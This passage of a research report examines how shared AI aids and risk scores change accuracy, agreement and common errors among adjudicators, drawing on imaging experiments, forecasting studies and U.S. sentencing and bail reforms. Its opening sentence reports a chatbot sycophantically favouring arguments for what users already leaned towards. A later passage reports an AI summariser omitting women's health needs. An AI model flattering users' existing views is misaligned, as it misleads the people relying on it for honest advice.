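In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that the chatbot they studied favoured arguments for whatever the user was already inclined to do. Users' choices still converged, but less than they otherwise would have.

### Yes-or-no decisions

An adjudicator must either grant or refuse a claim, so an error in judging its strength matters only if it puts the judgement on the wrong side of the legal threshold. Suppose a claim's true strength is 1 above the threshold, personal errors follow a bell curve, the shared human error on this claim happens to be zero, and w is again 0.5.

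| AI output on this claim | Adjudicators who wrongly refuse | Chance that two adjudicators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 28% | 40% |
| Accurate | 12% | 22% |
| Understates the claim by 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Understates the claim by 4 | 88% | 22% |

The accurate output and the worst one produce exactly the same amount of disagreement, as the simpler model would predict, but the output in between increases it. With that output, adjudicators' judgements move closer together but cluster around the threshold, so small differences decide the outcome. A moderately misleading aid can therefore make grants and refusals less consistent on some claims, while a very misleading one makes them more consistent.

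The effective number of opinions is also an imperfect guide to how often a majority will be right on yes-or-no decisions. Suppose nine adjudicators are each right 80 per cent of the time. On a quarter of claims they all copy the same AI output, which is also right 80 per cent of the time, and on the rest they decide independently. Their error correlation is 0.25, so their effective number of opinions is three. But their majority is right on 94 per cent of claims, compared with 90 per cent for three independent adjudicators of the same accuracy, because all nine still vote independently on three-quarters of claims.

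But all nine are wrong together on 5 per cent of claims, while three independent adjudicators would all be wrong on only 0.8 per cent. *The Phases of Hierarchy* concludes more generally that a majority's accuracy depends on how the votes depend on one another, which a single correlation can't describe.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of AI advisers. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time would all be wrong in about one case in 20 million. With a moderate common influence, they were all wrong in about 15 cases in 1,000. They also disagreed less often, so a person consulting the panel would have had less reason to doubt it.

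### Suggested answers and missing facts

The model describes an aid that recommends a decision or gives a score better than one that summarises. A recommendation works partly through anchoring, which means that people start from a suggested answer and don't move far enough away from it. The adjudicator still has other evidence and can reject the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this for yes-or-no decisions by adding up the three ways of being right:

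accuracy = h·a + h·(1 − a)·(1 − F) + (1 − h)·a·H

Here h and a are the chances that the adjudicator and the AI are right, assuming their errors are independent. When the two disagree, H is the chance that the adjudicator accepts correct advice and F is the chance that they accept wrong advice. Suppose h is 80 per cent, H is 60 per cent and F is 30 per cent, so the adjudicator can partly tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the adjudicator's error rate falls from 20 to about 12 per cent. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, the error rate rises to about 22 per cent.

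The chance that two adjudicators disagree falls from 32 per cent to 18 per cent with the better AI and to 29 per cent with the worse one. The chance that both are wrong falls from 4 per cent to 2.5 per cent with the better AI but rises to 8 per cent with the worse one.

Summaries mislead by leaving facts out, and an adjudicator can't object to an omission without knowing about the missing fact. Summaries written by people also leave things out, but a single model may leave out the same kind of thing across thousands of files.

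*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) compared AI summaries of male and female versions of 617 London care records that were otherwise the same. Google's Gemma model mentioned physical and mental health problems more often in the men's summaries. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were extremely rare, so the difference came mainly from omission. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference between the sexes, so the choice of model could determine whether summaries understate the needs of a whole class of people. Rickman didn't test whether the summaries changed anyone's care.

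A summary that omits a key fact can also cause many more wrong decisions without much changing how often adjudicators disagree. Suppose an asylum transcript mentions an arrest that should decide the claim in the applicant's favour. Without a summary, 70 per cent of adjudicators notice the arrest and 30 per cent wrongly refuse the claim, so two adjudicators would disagree 42 per cent of the time. The office then introduces a summary that leaves the arrest out. If only 40 per cent of adjudicators still read the transcript properly, and 70 per cent of those notice the arrest, 72 per cent of all adjudicators will wrongly refuse. Two adjudicators would then disagree 40 per cent of the time, down only slightly from 42 per cent.

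An office can guard against anchoring by having adjudicators record their own view before they see the AI's. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that this can preserve independent information, though seeing the advice early can supply knowledge a person lacks. Recording both views would help the office distinguish adjudicators who copied the AI's mistake from those who had already made it themselves. If the AI output is a summary, the safeguard works only if adjudicators read the transcript before forming their first view, and much of the reason for having a summary is to save them that reading.

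## What have experiments found when people share an AI adviser?

Researchers can test the shared-aid model's predictions on tasks with known answers, such as diagnosing a tumour or pricing an apartment. A full test would measure how accurate people are, how often they disagree and how often they make the same mistakes. Most studies measure only one or two of these, and their participants are medical trainees, radiologists, forecasters and people recruited online, not asylum adjudicators.

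In an early study from 2021, Fügener and colleagues examined AI advice using a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. The advice made people's choices more alike and more accurate, but people also lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what a person knows and the AI doesn't. In the simulation, groups with AI advice did far worse than groups without it.

An invented example shows how this can happen when a group decides by majority vote. An AI identifies 80 of 100 images correctly. Each person working alone gets 58 of those 80 right and 12 of the other 20, for a score of 70. If people err independently and the images within each set are equally hard, more than half of a very large group will be right on nearly every image, so a majority vote scores close to 100. With the AI's advice, each person gets 72 of the 80 right but only 6 of the 20. Individual scores rise to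 78, but the large group's score falls to about 80, because most people now repeat the AI's mistakes.

Fügener and colleagues measured accuracy and convergence, so the groups' poor results are indirect evidence of shared error. They suggest personalising the advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups. An asylum office might struggle to defend this, since it could mean giving adjudicators different advice about the same kind of claim.

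### Lung scans and three-person committees

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite at a large teaching hospital in China. In the first experiment, 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans attended a lecture and then a workshop on ten real cases. They then judged whether the growths on 30 lung scans were malignant or benign. The researchers randomly gave them AI help in the workshop, during the task, at both stages or at neither, with 84 trainees in each arm. The AI outlined the growth, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features of the scan. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly. Tissue examined after surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign growths.

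He and colleagues then formed every possible three-person committee within each arm and took each committee's majority answer. They compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if the members had erred independently. They also calculated a common-error score by counting, for each scan that a trainee got wrong, how many of the other 83 trainees in the same arm also got it wrong, and then averaging the counts.

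| AI help | One trainee's accuracy | Committee's accuracy | If errors were independent | Common-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 47.1 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 41.3 |
| Task only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 25.7 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 21.2 |

AI help during the task made individuals more accurate and improved committees' accuracy even more. The gap between the committees' actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if their members' errors were independent shrank from 5.1 percentage points to 2.3. This is one of the few experiments to measure both accuracy and shared error, although it didn't report disagreement separately.

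Higher accuracy lowers the common-error score to some extent, because people who make fewer errors have fewer in common. If each arm had spread its errors evenly over the scans, the score during the task would have been about 27 without AI and 20 with AI. The actual scores were 20 points above that level without AI and only 5 points above it with AI, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement.

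The remaining explanation may be that some scans were harder than others. The hospital's doctors had chosen ten easy, ten medium and ten hard ones. Unaided trainees would tend to fail on the same hard scans even without influencing one another, but the researchers' calculation of independent errors does not account for this. An AI that helped with the hard scans would therefore reduce shared error that people already had. In the terms of the shared-aid model, this AI seems to have removed more shared error than it added.

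It also made the remaining errors more one-sided. Trainees with AI help only during the task recognised about 71 per cent of the cancers, down from 79 per cent without AI. Their overall accuracy rose because they raised far fewer false alarms. An asylum office with the same pattern would make fewer mistakes overall but refuse more people who deserved protection. Trainees who had AI help in both phases showed no significant fall in the share of cancers they recognised.

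Trainees who saw the AI's annotations in the workshop and then worked alone were more accurate than those who never had AI help, but their committees fell further short of independence, by 6.4 points. The trainees had all learned from the same ten annotated cases, which may have taught them to look for the same things. This suggests that an office could create shared error by training new adjudicators on AI-annotated files, even if nobody used the AI on live claims.

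A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested what happened when AI help ended. One group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then judged the other 15 alone. They got 87.7 per cent of those right, compared with 77.8 per cent for trainees who had never had it. Their committees' shortfall was also smaller, at 2.6 points compared with 5.2. Trainees had evidently learned from using the AI, and this learning didn't make their later errors more alike.

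### Why the two results could both be right

The AI was much more accurate than the trainees, but they didn't follow it blindly. On the five scans it misclassified, trainees who had AI help only during the task still answered correctly 67 per cent of the time. They had reasons to think for themselves, since they could see the full scan throughout, the researchers had warned them that the AI could be wrong, and the best performers won prizes. A busy adjudicator who reads a summary instead of the transcript is less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

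Group size may also matter. In the invented example with 100 images, the very large group's score fell from nearly 100 to about 80. With the same advice and individual answers, a three-person committee's score would rise from 78 to 82. Small committees benefit less from the variety of unaided opinions, so they lose less when that variety shrinks. The same AI might therefore help a three-member appeal panel but harm decisions made by the vote of a much larger group.

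The overlap between human and AI errors affects how people respond to advice as well as how much they can gain from it. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) tested this with 901 people, who predicted whether defendants would reoffend, whether speed daters wanted to meet again or whether people in photographs were over 21. The researchers built equally accurate aids that erred where most people erred, where most people were right, or at random. Participants answered each of 50 questions before and after seeing the advice.

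When an aid contradicted them, people were more likely to accept its advice if its errors resembled human ones. Aids with the opposite errors still changed more decisions, because they contradicted people more often, and they improved accuracy slightly more. The study didn't measure whether participants came to share errors, but its results suggest a trade-off. An AI trained on past asylum decisions may make the mistakes that adjudicators find easiest to believe, while one with different errors could correct some of those mistakes but introduce new ones on claims that most adjudicators would have decided correctly.

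People can also misjudge what it means when an AI agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap, and so counts the shared evidence twice. For example, an adjudicator who has read a country report might take an AI summary of the same report as confirmation.

### Moving people towards an AI, or towards the majority

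*(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to make people more consistent. In the study, 643 Americans estimated the prices of 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates in one of five ways. The table shows how much closer the estimates moved, on average, to the true price (accuracy) and to the average participant's estimate (consistency).

| How participants reviewed their estimates | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
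|---|---|---|
| One at a time, without help | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| In random pairs | $400 | −$7,800 |
| One at a time, with an AI's price estimate | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| In pairs that they had ranked differently from most people | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| In such pairs, with the majority's ranking shown | $28,100 | $26,300 |

The first two methods had no significant effect on accuracy or consistency. The AI's price estimate had by far the largest effect on both. Participants had tended to guess too low, and reviewing their estimates reduced that bias, so their estimates weren't just converging on a wrong answer. The researchers didn't measure how strongly individual errors were correlated.

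The software behind the last two methods was trained only on which of two apartments most people thought was more expensive, not on true prices. It then picked out pairs that a participant had ranked the other way. This resembles Hertz and colleagues' proposal to alert asylum adjudicators whose decisions stray from the average. The software improved accuracy because the majority was usually right, and its rankings matched the true order of prices 88.5 per cent of the time. Nobody has a comparable figure for asylum. If most adjudicators misunderstood a type of claim, the same method would push the few who understood it towards the majority's mistake.

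A pilot study for the same project used a much weaker AI, which was right 58 per cent of the time about whether defendants would reoffend. Its advice didn't significantly change consistency. It increased agreement on some cases but created disagreement on others by persuading some people who had been right to change their minds. The shared-aid model predicts such disagreement for yes-or-no decisions when wrong advice moves people's judgements close to the threshold.

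People can also converge when there is no right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, ranging from stock-market forecasts to decisions about sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either had no chat, chatted with an ordinary AI or chatted with an AI told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chat narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that AI advice would push people further apart.

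In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. But convergence did not differ significantly between these tasks and those that depended on personal preferences, and participants became more confident in both. If adjudicators react similarly, an office's staff could agree more and feel surer of their decisions even on questions that the law leaves open. However, each participant had a separate conversation, which is a looser kind of sharing than everyone reading the same summary. The experiment measured accuracy and convergence but not shared error.

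### When researchers make the AI wrong on purpose

The clearest evidence that an AI can lead many people to make the same error comes from experiments with deliberately wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 scans and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

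| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These accuracy figures also suggest how often readers disagreed. If all the scans were equally hard and readers erred independently, two inexperienced readers would disagree on about 32 per cent of scans, whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong. The chance that both were wrong would rise from 4 per cent when the suggestion was right to 64 per cent when it was wrong. For two very experienced readers, the chance of disagreement would rise from 29 to 50 per cent, because about half of such readers resisted the bad advice. An office of experienced adjudicators might therefore notice a faulty AI through growing disagreement, while an office of new recruits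 might not.

The mammography study compares accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, not with unaided reading, so the drop includes the loss of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. Almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which would be a high error rate for a real product. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before and after seeing the AI's output. Wrong output reduced their accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, while correct output raised it by 13.4. Interpreting the images first may have protected them, but the tasks and readers also differed from those in the mammography study.

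Warnings don't reliably solve the problem. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The review also describes a pathology assistant that improved readers' overall performance but led them to accept its mistakes on hard cases. Good average results can therefore hide errors that readers share on hard cases, where a second opinion is most valuable.

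### Keeping human and AI judgements apart

If seeing the AI's answer spreads its mistakes, an office could collect the human judgement separately. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who has seen no AI advice breaks the tie.

The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. They combined answers that people had already given without AI help, so nobody actually served as a tiebreaker.

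The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when the datasets were pooled. People receiving advice were often too reluctant to change their answers. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, whereas an independent tiebreaker chose the AI's answer 71 per cent of the time.

When the AI was wrong, the tree did worse by about 12 points. People receiving advice rejected the AI's answer 80 per cent of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. Tiebreakers, who had not seen the AI's answer, decided against it only 47 per cent of the time and made the same mistake in the rest. The cases were presumably misleading to both people and the AI. A manager who found the same mistakes in an office that shared an AI might easily blame it for errors that people would have made anyway.

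The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. The tree needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The study measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how much shared error remained. In asylum cases, the procedure would require an AI that recommends an outcome, which the British summary and search tools don't do. It would also miss any claim that the first adjudicator and the AI both got wrong, because their agreement would decide the claim.

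Asking several AIs for advice gives people another way to see disagreement, but it doesn't always help them. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted incomes, reoffending and dating choices with advice from panels of AIs. A panel of three improved accuracy in most cases, whether or not its members agreed. An almost even split among five AIs seemed to leave people uncertain and made the advice less useful.

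### Three models and a crowd of forecasters

Experiments can show that people follow an AI's mistakes during a session of about an hour. Spiro looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. In 2025 Spiro put 568 settled yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Spiro measured a model's error as its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no).

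The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer was yes. Some models' training data may have contained the answers, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three answered correctly and with extreme confidence. The average correlation on the other 414 questions was 0.78.

A correlation this high doesn't prove that the models had the same flaws, because their errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a series of coin tosses and make independent guesses scattered around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.86 because neither can foresee the tosses. Asking both forecasters adds little accuracy. Spiro's figures suggest the same for the three models, but part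 of the reason may be that some events are hard to predict.

Spiro then asked whether the models' errors had spread to people. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But both might have been approaching the truth as news came in, so Spiro estimated

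change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast) + random error

Here β₁ measures movement towards the truth and β₂ measures any additional pull towards the models. Spiro estimated β₂ at 0.023 (p = 0.36), and so detected no transfer. If the models' forecast was 20 points above the crowd's, an effect of that size would have raised the crowd's forecast by about half a point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of half a point to a rise of about one and a half. The spread of the crowd's forecasts also did not change.

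The test had only a 23 per cent chance (its power) of detecting an effect of the size estimated. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would raise the power to 80 per cent, but this looks too low. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the study would need about 1,300.

The correlation between human and model biases also fell, from 0.87 before ChatGPT's release to −0.28 afterwards. Only 60 of the questions in that comparison came from the later period, and a change that large could easily be due to chance.

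The main test is further weakened because none of the three models was available in February 2023. Forecasters could have consulted only earlier models, which may have made different mistakes. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to an AI, because their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models.

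## Did judges differ less after courts adopted guidelines and risk scores?

American criminal courts have tried sentencing guidelines and risk scores as shared guidance on real cases. Both are simpler than a modern AI aid. The guidelines are a printed grid, and a risk score adds up points for things like past convictions. But both can give every judge the same suggested answer, and researchers have studied their effects for decades.

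### Sentencing by grid

Congress created a Sentencing Commission in 1984 to write binding guidelines, partly in response to the kind of disagreement that Partridge and Eldridge had documented. From November 1987, federal judges scored the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record, then looked up the two scores in a grid of 258 boxes. Each box gave a range of sentences, with the top at most 25 per cent above the bottom, and judges needed a recognised reason to go outside it.

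Anderson and colleagues compared judges in offices that assigned cases at random, using a statistical model that allowed for chance. In 1986–87, the expected gap between two judges in the same office was 17 per cent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, it was 11 per cent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

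In the shared-aid model, differences in leniency are proportional to 1 − w, where w is the weight judges give the guidelines, so a fall from 17 to 11 per cent corresponds to a weight of only about a third. That is low for binding rules, partly because the guidelines didn't apply to crimes committed before November 1987, which left out about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989.

The guidelines may not have caused all of even this modest change. Congress introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect these contributed substantially. Their most cautious comparison, which followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, found a fall from about 17 to 13 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. Before the reform, parole authorities used their own grid to decide when to release prisoners, so the time people served may have varied less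 than the sentences judges announced.

None of these figures measures whether the sentences were right. Anderson and colleagues count only variation that comes from which judge handles the case. If every judge follows rules that punish crack cocaine more severely than the same amount of powder cocaine, that difference adds nothing to the variation between judges, even if it is unjust.

The Sentencing Commission made a related mistake in its own 1991 evaluation. It grouped cases by the factors the guidelines treated as relevant, then found that sentences within each group had become more alike. Anderson and colleagues point out that this only confirmed that judges were following the guidelines. An asylum office would repeat the mistake if it judged an AI aid by how often adjudicators agreed with the aid.

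Binding judges also gave more influence to people who acted earlier in the case. The sentence now depended more on which charge the prosecutor chose and how much of a drug an undercover agent decided to buy. Judges could reduce a sentence for helping the authorities only if the prosecutor requested it, and prosecutors' practices varied widely. In 1994, judges granted these reductions in 8.5 per cent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 per cent in eastern Pennsylvania. Something similar could happen in asylum offices where one official interviews the applicant and another decides. If the second official relies on an AI summary of the interview, the outcome may depend more on who asked the questions and less on who decides.

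### When the guidelines became advisory

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the recommended range, but they could depart from it more freely, and in 2007 the Court told appeal courts to defer more to the sentencing judge. The change was roughly the reverse of introducing a shared aid, so the model predicts that sentences would differ more between judges afterward.

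They did. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang 2013) linked federal sentences from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who imposed them, and dropped courthouses whose caseloads failed a test of random assignment. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences that were 2.6 months longer. After the 2007 decisions, the difference was 5.3 months.

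The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) found that differences between judges kept growing, though more slowly after 2011. It measured how far judges in 30 cities stood above or below their city's average. The average gap between a city's two most extreme judges rose from 18.2 points just after *Booker* to 27.6 in the latest period. The average standard deviation, which uses every judge, rose from 5.8 to 8.3. In the latest period, the gap was 63.8 points in Philadelphia and 6.9 in Oklahoma City.

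The reversal rate fell as differences between judges grew. Yang calculated that appeal courts reversed or sent back 36 per cent of appealed sentences in 2006 but only 26 per cent in 2008. The likelier explanation is that the appeal courts had started applying a more deferential test, so the fall could be mistaken for an improvement in sentencing.

The journal version, Yang's *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (2014), found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than those who had worked under the mandatory system. The earlier judges seem to have kept habits they formed under the old rules. If asylum adjudicators behaved similarly, experienced staff might keep making some of a faulty aid's mistakes after their office withdrew it. Comparing decisions before and after the withdrawal would then understate the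 harm the aid had done.

Yang also found signs that prosecutors chose when to seek mandatory minimums based on which judge had the case, so some of the gap between judges may come from how prosecutors reacted to them. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because prosecutors react after they learn who the judge is.

### Risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia

Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or, before trial, to miss a court date. Kentucky made them a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, with a presumption that low- and moderate-risk defendants should go free without putting up money. Virginia adopted a score statewide in 2002 to identify the lowest-risk 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders, so that judges could divert them to probation, community sanctions or a shorter stay in jail. Judges in both states still made the final decision. The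 table gives the results from Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

| | Kentucky | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate before and after the reform | 63% and 67% released before trial | 34% and 33% diverted |
| How often the median judge followed a lenient recommendation | 37% | About 40% |
| Strictest judges | Almost never | About 20% |
| Most lenient judges | More than 70% | Almost 70% |

Kentucky's overall rate covers low- and moderate-risk defendants, while Virginia's covers everyone eligible for a score. If Kentucky's judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points instead of 4. Even the 4-point rise disappeared within a couple of years.

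The scores clearly didn't make judges alike, so an office can't assume its staff will follow an aid just because everyone receives it. These figures can't show whether inter-adjudicator variance rose or fell, because Stevenson and Doleac give each judge's rate only after the reform. The ranges also mix differences between judges with differences between counties, and chance will have pushed some judges with few cases towards the extremes.

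### The same recommendation before different judges

Kentucky's reform also let researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges could already get risk information before June 2011. The reform added an explicit recommendation of lenient bail (no money bail) for defendants who scored below 14. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared changes for these defendants with changes for higher-scoring ones, who got no such recommendation.

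The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 10 to 15 percentage points. Total releases rose much less, presumably because many of these defendants would have paid their bail and gone free anyway.

Some judges may not have looked at the risk information before the reform, so part of the effect could come from judges learning the defendant's risk. To check this, Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by 14 or 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. Albright suggests that the recommendation made judges more willing to be lenient because, if a released defendant committed a crime, some of the blame would fall on the legislators who had designed the policy.

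Asylum adjudicators who fear criticism might likewise follow an AI recommendation to protect themselves. Their decisions would then become more alike even if they had learned nothing about the claims. The British summary and search tools offer less of this protection because they don't recommend an outcome.

The recommendation also raised the rate of lenient bail more for white defendants (17.5 percentage points) than for Black defendants (9.4 points). Before the reform, defendants of both races with scores below 14 had received lenient bail at similar rates, but afterwards white defendants were about 10 points more likely to get it.

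Most of this difference arose because judges responded differently to the reform. When Albright allowed each judge's response to vary, the remaining racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. If the Black share of one judge's caseload was 10 percentage points higher than another's, that judge's response was, on average, 4.1 points smaller.

This is a large-scale example of the unequal reliance described in the shared-aid model. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely to get lenient bail even if judges had always followed the recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points. Asylum offices that specialise in particular nationalities could produce similar gaps if some offices relied on a shared tool more than others.

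### What happens to people after release

Bail decisions allow a partial check on accuracy that asylum decisions do not. The judge has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and if the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether either happened.

Suppose two judges each receive 100 comparable defendants. The stricter judge releases 60, and 6 of them miss court or get arrested again. The more lenient judge releases 80, and 10 of them do. The stricter judge has released 54 people who caused no trouble and the lenient judge 70, so the stricter judge must have detained at least 16 people who would have caused none. (Norris used an unusually lenient Canadian judge in much the same way.) Nobody can observe what the 20 people the lenient judge detained would have done.

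The same records could distinguish a court like the North office from one like the South office. If a court adopts a score and releases as many people as before, but fewer of them get into trouble, its judges have probably become better at recognising risk. If the judges all start following a bad score, they may agree more often while more of the people they release get into trouble. The check is imperfect because arrests depend on policing as well as behaviour. It also fits bail better than sentencing, where judges also consider blame and punishment.

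Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, ran a version of this test on sentencing in Virginia. To check first whether the score affected decisions, they compared offenders just either side of the cut-off for recommended diversion. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter, though the two groups posed almost the same risk. To that extent, the shared tool made judges treat similar people differently, because its recommendation changed abruptly at the cut-off.

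Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after Virginia adopted the score. Overall use of prison and jail for nonviolent offenders did not change, but judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. If the scores had helped judges recognise who was dangerous, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

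The gains in simulations had been much larger. In one that Stevenson and Doleac cite, letting an algorithm decide pretrial detention reduced crime by up to 24 per cent without increasing the jail population. Virginia's judges kept their discretion and used it most noticeably for young offenders. Young offenders tend to get high risk scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Full compliance with the scores would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but the actual increase was 4 points.

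The judges may have been lenient because they were pursuing an aim other than preventing reoffending, one that many people would share. Someone who measured accuracy only by reoffending would count much of this leniency as error, which is why Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research may have overestimated how badly judges predict crime. Asylum adjudicators have less room for such aims because the legal test concerns the risk to the applicant.

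Reoffending is also hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation. Such a score can still sort people into groups with higher and lower average risk, but it may add little to what a judge can learn from the case file. The score influenced Virginia judges' decisions less over time, which suggests that they came to a similar view.

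Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Virginia as a whole, although they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. But disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to excuse a high score when the defendant was white.

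The state used a separate score for sex offenders only to authorise longer sentences for those with high scores, but the unintended effect was that sex offenders' sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political blame, and Albright makes a similar argument about bail in Kentucky.

An asylum office could test whether adjudicators decide differently when an aid's output changes, as the Virginia study did with judges. But it couldn't repeat the study's analysis of reoffending, because asylum records contain no comparable outcome.

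## How can errors that adjudicators share be measured?

To measure shared error directly, we need the right answers and separate decisions on the same files, and asylum records lack both. Duplicate adjudication can supply the decisions. The right answers are much harder to get, so we will assume for now that they are known, which makes the statistics easier to follow.

### Two adjudicators and a hundred files

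Two adjudicators separately decide the same 100 files, and each gets 20 of them wrong.

| | Second adjudicator right | Second adjudicator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First adjudicator right | 72 | 8 |
| First adjudicator wrong | 8 | 12 |

The both-wrong rate is 12 per cent. If the adjudicators erred independently, it would be 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 per cent, which is the independence baseline in its simplest form. The error correlation rescales the difference between the two figures:

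(0.12 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

If the adjudicators have different error rates, e₁ and e₂, the baseline is e₁e₂ and the denominator is √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

Chance is unlikely to explain 12 joint errors. Independent adjudicators with these error rates would make between one and eight joint errors in 100 files about 96 per cent of the time. Testing more accurate adjudicators would require many more files, because two people who each err independently on 5 per cent of files would make only one joint error in every 400 files on average.

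The North and South offices in the earlier example ended up with the same level of disagreement, but these figures distinguish them. In North, two adjudicators would both be wrong on 0.25 per cent of files, with an error correlation of zero. In South, they would both be wrong on 18 per cent, with a correlation of 0.73. An office should report both numbers, because a correlation of 0.5 is alarming when adjudicators err on a fifth of files, but when they err on 1 per cent, they are both wrong on only one file in 200.

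### More adjudicators and more ways to be wrong

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a ratio that works for any number of deciders, human or machine. It divides the share of people whom every decider fails by the share expected if the deciders' failures were independent, which is the product of their failure rates. In the example, the ratio is 12 / 4, or 3.

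*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) tested three commercial AI systems on each of eleven datasets. On every dataset, all three failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of voice recordings, they all failed on 12.9 per cent of clips, about five times the expected rate. On another, they all failed on only 0.2 per cent, but this was about 200 times the expected rate because each system rarely made mistakes. A large ratio of observed to expected failures can therefore describe a rare problem. The maximum possible ratio also falls as error rates rise. It is 5 for two adjudicators who each err on 20 per cent of files, and 2 if they each err on half.

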